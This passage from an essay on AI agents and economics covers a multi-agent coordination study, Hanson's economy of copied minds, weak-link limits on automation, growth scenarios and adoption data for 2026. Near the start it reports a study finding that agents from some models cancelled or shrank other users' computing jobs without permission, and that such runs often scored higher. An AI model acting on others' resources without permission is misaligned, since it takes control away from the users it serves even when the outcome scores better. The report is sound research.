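In a market, different agents usually act for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent acting for everybody. It used 77 scenarios in which several users shared a resource and could not all have everything they asked for. Either one agent, the coordinator, received all the requests, or each user had a separate agent. Current models could easily handle each request alone, so a difference in results would reflect how well the agents coordinated.

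In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

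Some of the other models had the opposite fault. Their agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the agents freed computing power for more valuable work.

The gap between the teams and the coordinator was smaller in other tasks. When four agents had to get their users' code changes accepted before a deadline, Opus 5 teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value and the coordinator achieved 92 per cent. When agents had to fit urgent patients into a full clinic, the teams succeeded in 71 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 84 per cent. Opus 5 agents in the clinic did better when they could not message each other but could still read shared notes about the patients.

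Group orders for food and travel went wrong mostly because of timing. One user would have a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but the request was in its context at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Overall, the coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams did.

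Simple rules closed much of the gap. In the clinic, instructions that included a ban on postponing urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams, this time stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This turned 73 per cent of the failures into successes, compared with 46 per cent when the attempts were rerun unchanged. With the shared computing budget, a leader told to rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen.

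These rules and leaders are small institutions, and the separate agents did badly largely because they started without any. The experiments also had no prices. The researchers' agents all drew on one budget and had no allowances of their own to spend or trade, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would behave in a market.

The coordinator was a kind of central planner. It did well, but it served at most a few dozen people and could fit all their requests into one context, conditions that Hayek's planner never had. A single AI may plan well for a laboratory or a clinic and still fail for a city, where it would have to summarise what millions of people want.

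### An economy made of copies

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of a whole economy of copied minds. Its "ems" are emulations of particular human brains, the same hypothetical technology that Shulman used in his argument about superorganisms. Hanson keeps most of standard economics and asks what changes when a worker can be copied like a file.

Wages would change most in Hanson's economy of ems (emulated human brains), because ems can be copied. Suppose an em can earn $50,000 a year, and the computing power and energy to run it cost $20,000. Anyone who makes another copy gains $30,000 a year, so people keep making copies until competition among ems pushes pay down to about $20,000. Hanson therefore expects most ems to earn little more than they cost to run, even though they are extremely able. He also expects most ems to descend from the few hundred people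 whose copies are most productive, and copies of the same person to form clans whose members trust each other.

Hanson expects a typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed. A signal takes at least a tenth of a second to travel through optical fibre to a city 10,000 kilometres away and back, which such an em would experience as a wait of at least 100 seconds. Ems that need to talk to each other would therefore crowd together in a few very dense cities.

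Hanson guesses that this economy could double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. It would have to build computers, power stations and cooling systems as fast as it copied minds. Copying a mind is nearly instantaneous, so the growth rate would depend mainly on how fast machines can make more machines.

Unlike a language model, an em is a person who wants things, can own property and can refuse a job. A company that owns a model can rent out every copy of it, so a handful of companies may sell AI labour, instead of billions of workers each selling their own. If those companies face little competition, the price of AI labour could stay well above its running cost.

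Genewein and colleagues expect prices to fall anyway. They estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI job at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Buyers would then treat AI work as a standard commodity and switch freely between suppliers, which the paper calls *cognitive industrialization*. It adds that tasks that still need people would become the economy's bottlenecks. Hanson's ems have no such bottlenecks, because they can do every job a human can.

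### Weak links

Economists call a task a *weak link* if output depends on it and nothing else can take its place. A car without brakes, for example, is worth far less than a complete car, even if every other part works. When tasks are complements in this way, the scarcest one limits total output, however cheap the others become.

Suppose each unit of a product needs one hour of work on each of ten different tasks, and 100 people share the tasks equally. Ten people work on each task, so they make ten units an hour. Then AIs take over five of the tasks and can do as much of that work as needed. If the 50 people who did those tasks can't learn the other five, output stays at ten units an hour, and half the workforce has nothing to do. If they can all switch, 20 people work on each remaining task and output doubles to 20 units an hour. Adding more AIs would not raise output further, because people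 still have to do the other five tasks.

The result depends on how far buyers and producers can substitute cheap tasks for scarce ones. The table uses the production function from the comparison of AI companies, with half of the tasks free and people doing the other half.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if displaced workers can't switch | Output if they all switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 2 times |
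| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

If tasks cannot substitute for one another and workers can always switch to the tasks that remain, automating a share *s* of the tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). This is Amdahl's limit again, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

While output is limited by tasks that only people can do, cheap AI makes each worker more productive, and wages for those tasks can rise. Once AI can do those tasks too, people have to compete with copies of the AI, and wages fall towards the cost of running one, as in Hanson's economy. A country could therefore see decades of good wages followed by a sharp fall, with little warning in the early years.

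*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the United States economy up to 2030, allowing for displaced workers searching for new jobs. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The output figures below come from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026).

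| Scenario | US output in January 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 trillion | |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8% higher |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32% higher |

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, and the median answers fit the substantial scenario. The paper comes from Anthropic's research institute. Even in its extreme scenario, growth is much slower than Hanson's monthly doubling.

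### Growth from research, or from everything else?

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI argues that AI will add more to growth by doing ordinary jobs than by doing research, which is the work people usually imagine for a country of geniuses.

Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. About half of this growth came from *capital deepening*, meaning that each worker had more equipment. Privately funded research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points, or 10 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that public research contributed about as much, which brings all research to roughly 20 per cent. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods explain much of the rest.

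Epoch AI also estimates that one per cent more labour would now raise American output by about 0.6 per cent, around five times the effect of one per cent more research. If those ratios held for very large changes, ten times the labour would multiply output by 4, and ten times the research would multiply it by only 1.3. A higher estimate of research's effect, based on work by Bloom and colleagues, implies that ten times the research would double output.

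This accounting probably understates research's contribution. Firms buy new machines partly because someone has invented better ones, and without new technology each additional machine adds less than the last. In standard growth theory, part of capital deepening is therefore a delayed effect of better technology. With Epoch AI's figure of 0.6 for labour, research's 0.4 percentage points would eventually become about 0.67, which is still only 35 per cent of the growth in output per hour.

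Past shares may also be a poor guide if AI changes what is scarce. Research contributed little partly because there were few researchers and good ones were hard to find. Amodei argues that a large supply of talent would speed up discovery in biology tenfold. Growth accounting can't refute this, because no country has ever had that many able researchers. Curing Alzheimer's disease would also be worth far more to people than it would add to measured output.

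The two sides also disagree about which jobs AI will take over first. Epoch AI lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or directing studies. By the time AI could do all of a scientist's job, it could do most other people's jobs too, so widespread automation would come before a research boom.

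That order is less likely for research on AI itself, which people do almost entirely on computers. AI companies pay their researchers very high salaries, know the work well and don't need a licence to automate it. A failed idea in AI research also does less harm than a failed operation in surgery. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, while much of the economy hardly uses it, which fits this view better than Epoch AI's.

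But AI research would not become the main source of growth just because it was automated first. Shortages of computing power might limit how much it sped up, and its products would still have to reach hospitals, farms and building sites. Better research would remove the weak links in those places only once somebody used it to build machines that could do the remaining tasks. The two routes also depend on each other, since wider automation would make the chips and power stations that AI research needs.

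### What the figures for 2026 can show

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 per cent of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than the year before. Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

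Amodei and Patel disagree about why companies adopt AI slowly. Amodei told Patel that a large company has to get a new tool past its lawyers and security staff, persuade its managers and then introduce it to thousands of employees. He thought a country of geniuses might take one or two years, or conceivably five, to start earning trillions of dollars. Patel replied that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee can't read all the company's files in minutes and might turn out to be a bad choice. He argued that companies would find AIs easier to take on than people if AIs could really do the jobs.

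McCrory's explanation is closer to Amodei's. According to 赵, McCrory said that firms first have to spend heavily on reorganising their data and their work, so the gains come late. He estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth as its use spreads over the next decade, based on the time people save on tasks they already give to Anthropic's models. That would roughly double the average rate since 1988. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, replied that weak links could limit the overall gain.

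These figures are good evidence that no country of geniuses was at work in the wider economy in 2026. Amodei said that if one existed, "we would know it". The figures are also evidence against the idea that firms adopt a new model as soon as it appears.

They are much weaker evidence about later systems. A business counts as an AI user whether it drafts a few emails with a chatbot or runs a thousand agents. Spending on data centres raises measured output before the AIs inside them have produced anything, so fast growth can be misleading too. And if weak links strongly limit output, both optimists and sceptics should expect slow productivity growth at this stage. In the example with no substitution, automating the first 10 per cent of tasks raises output by only 11 per cent, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten.
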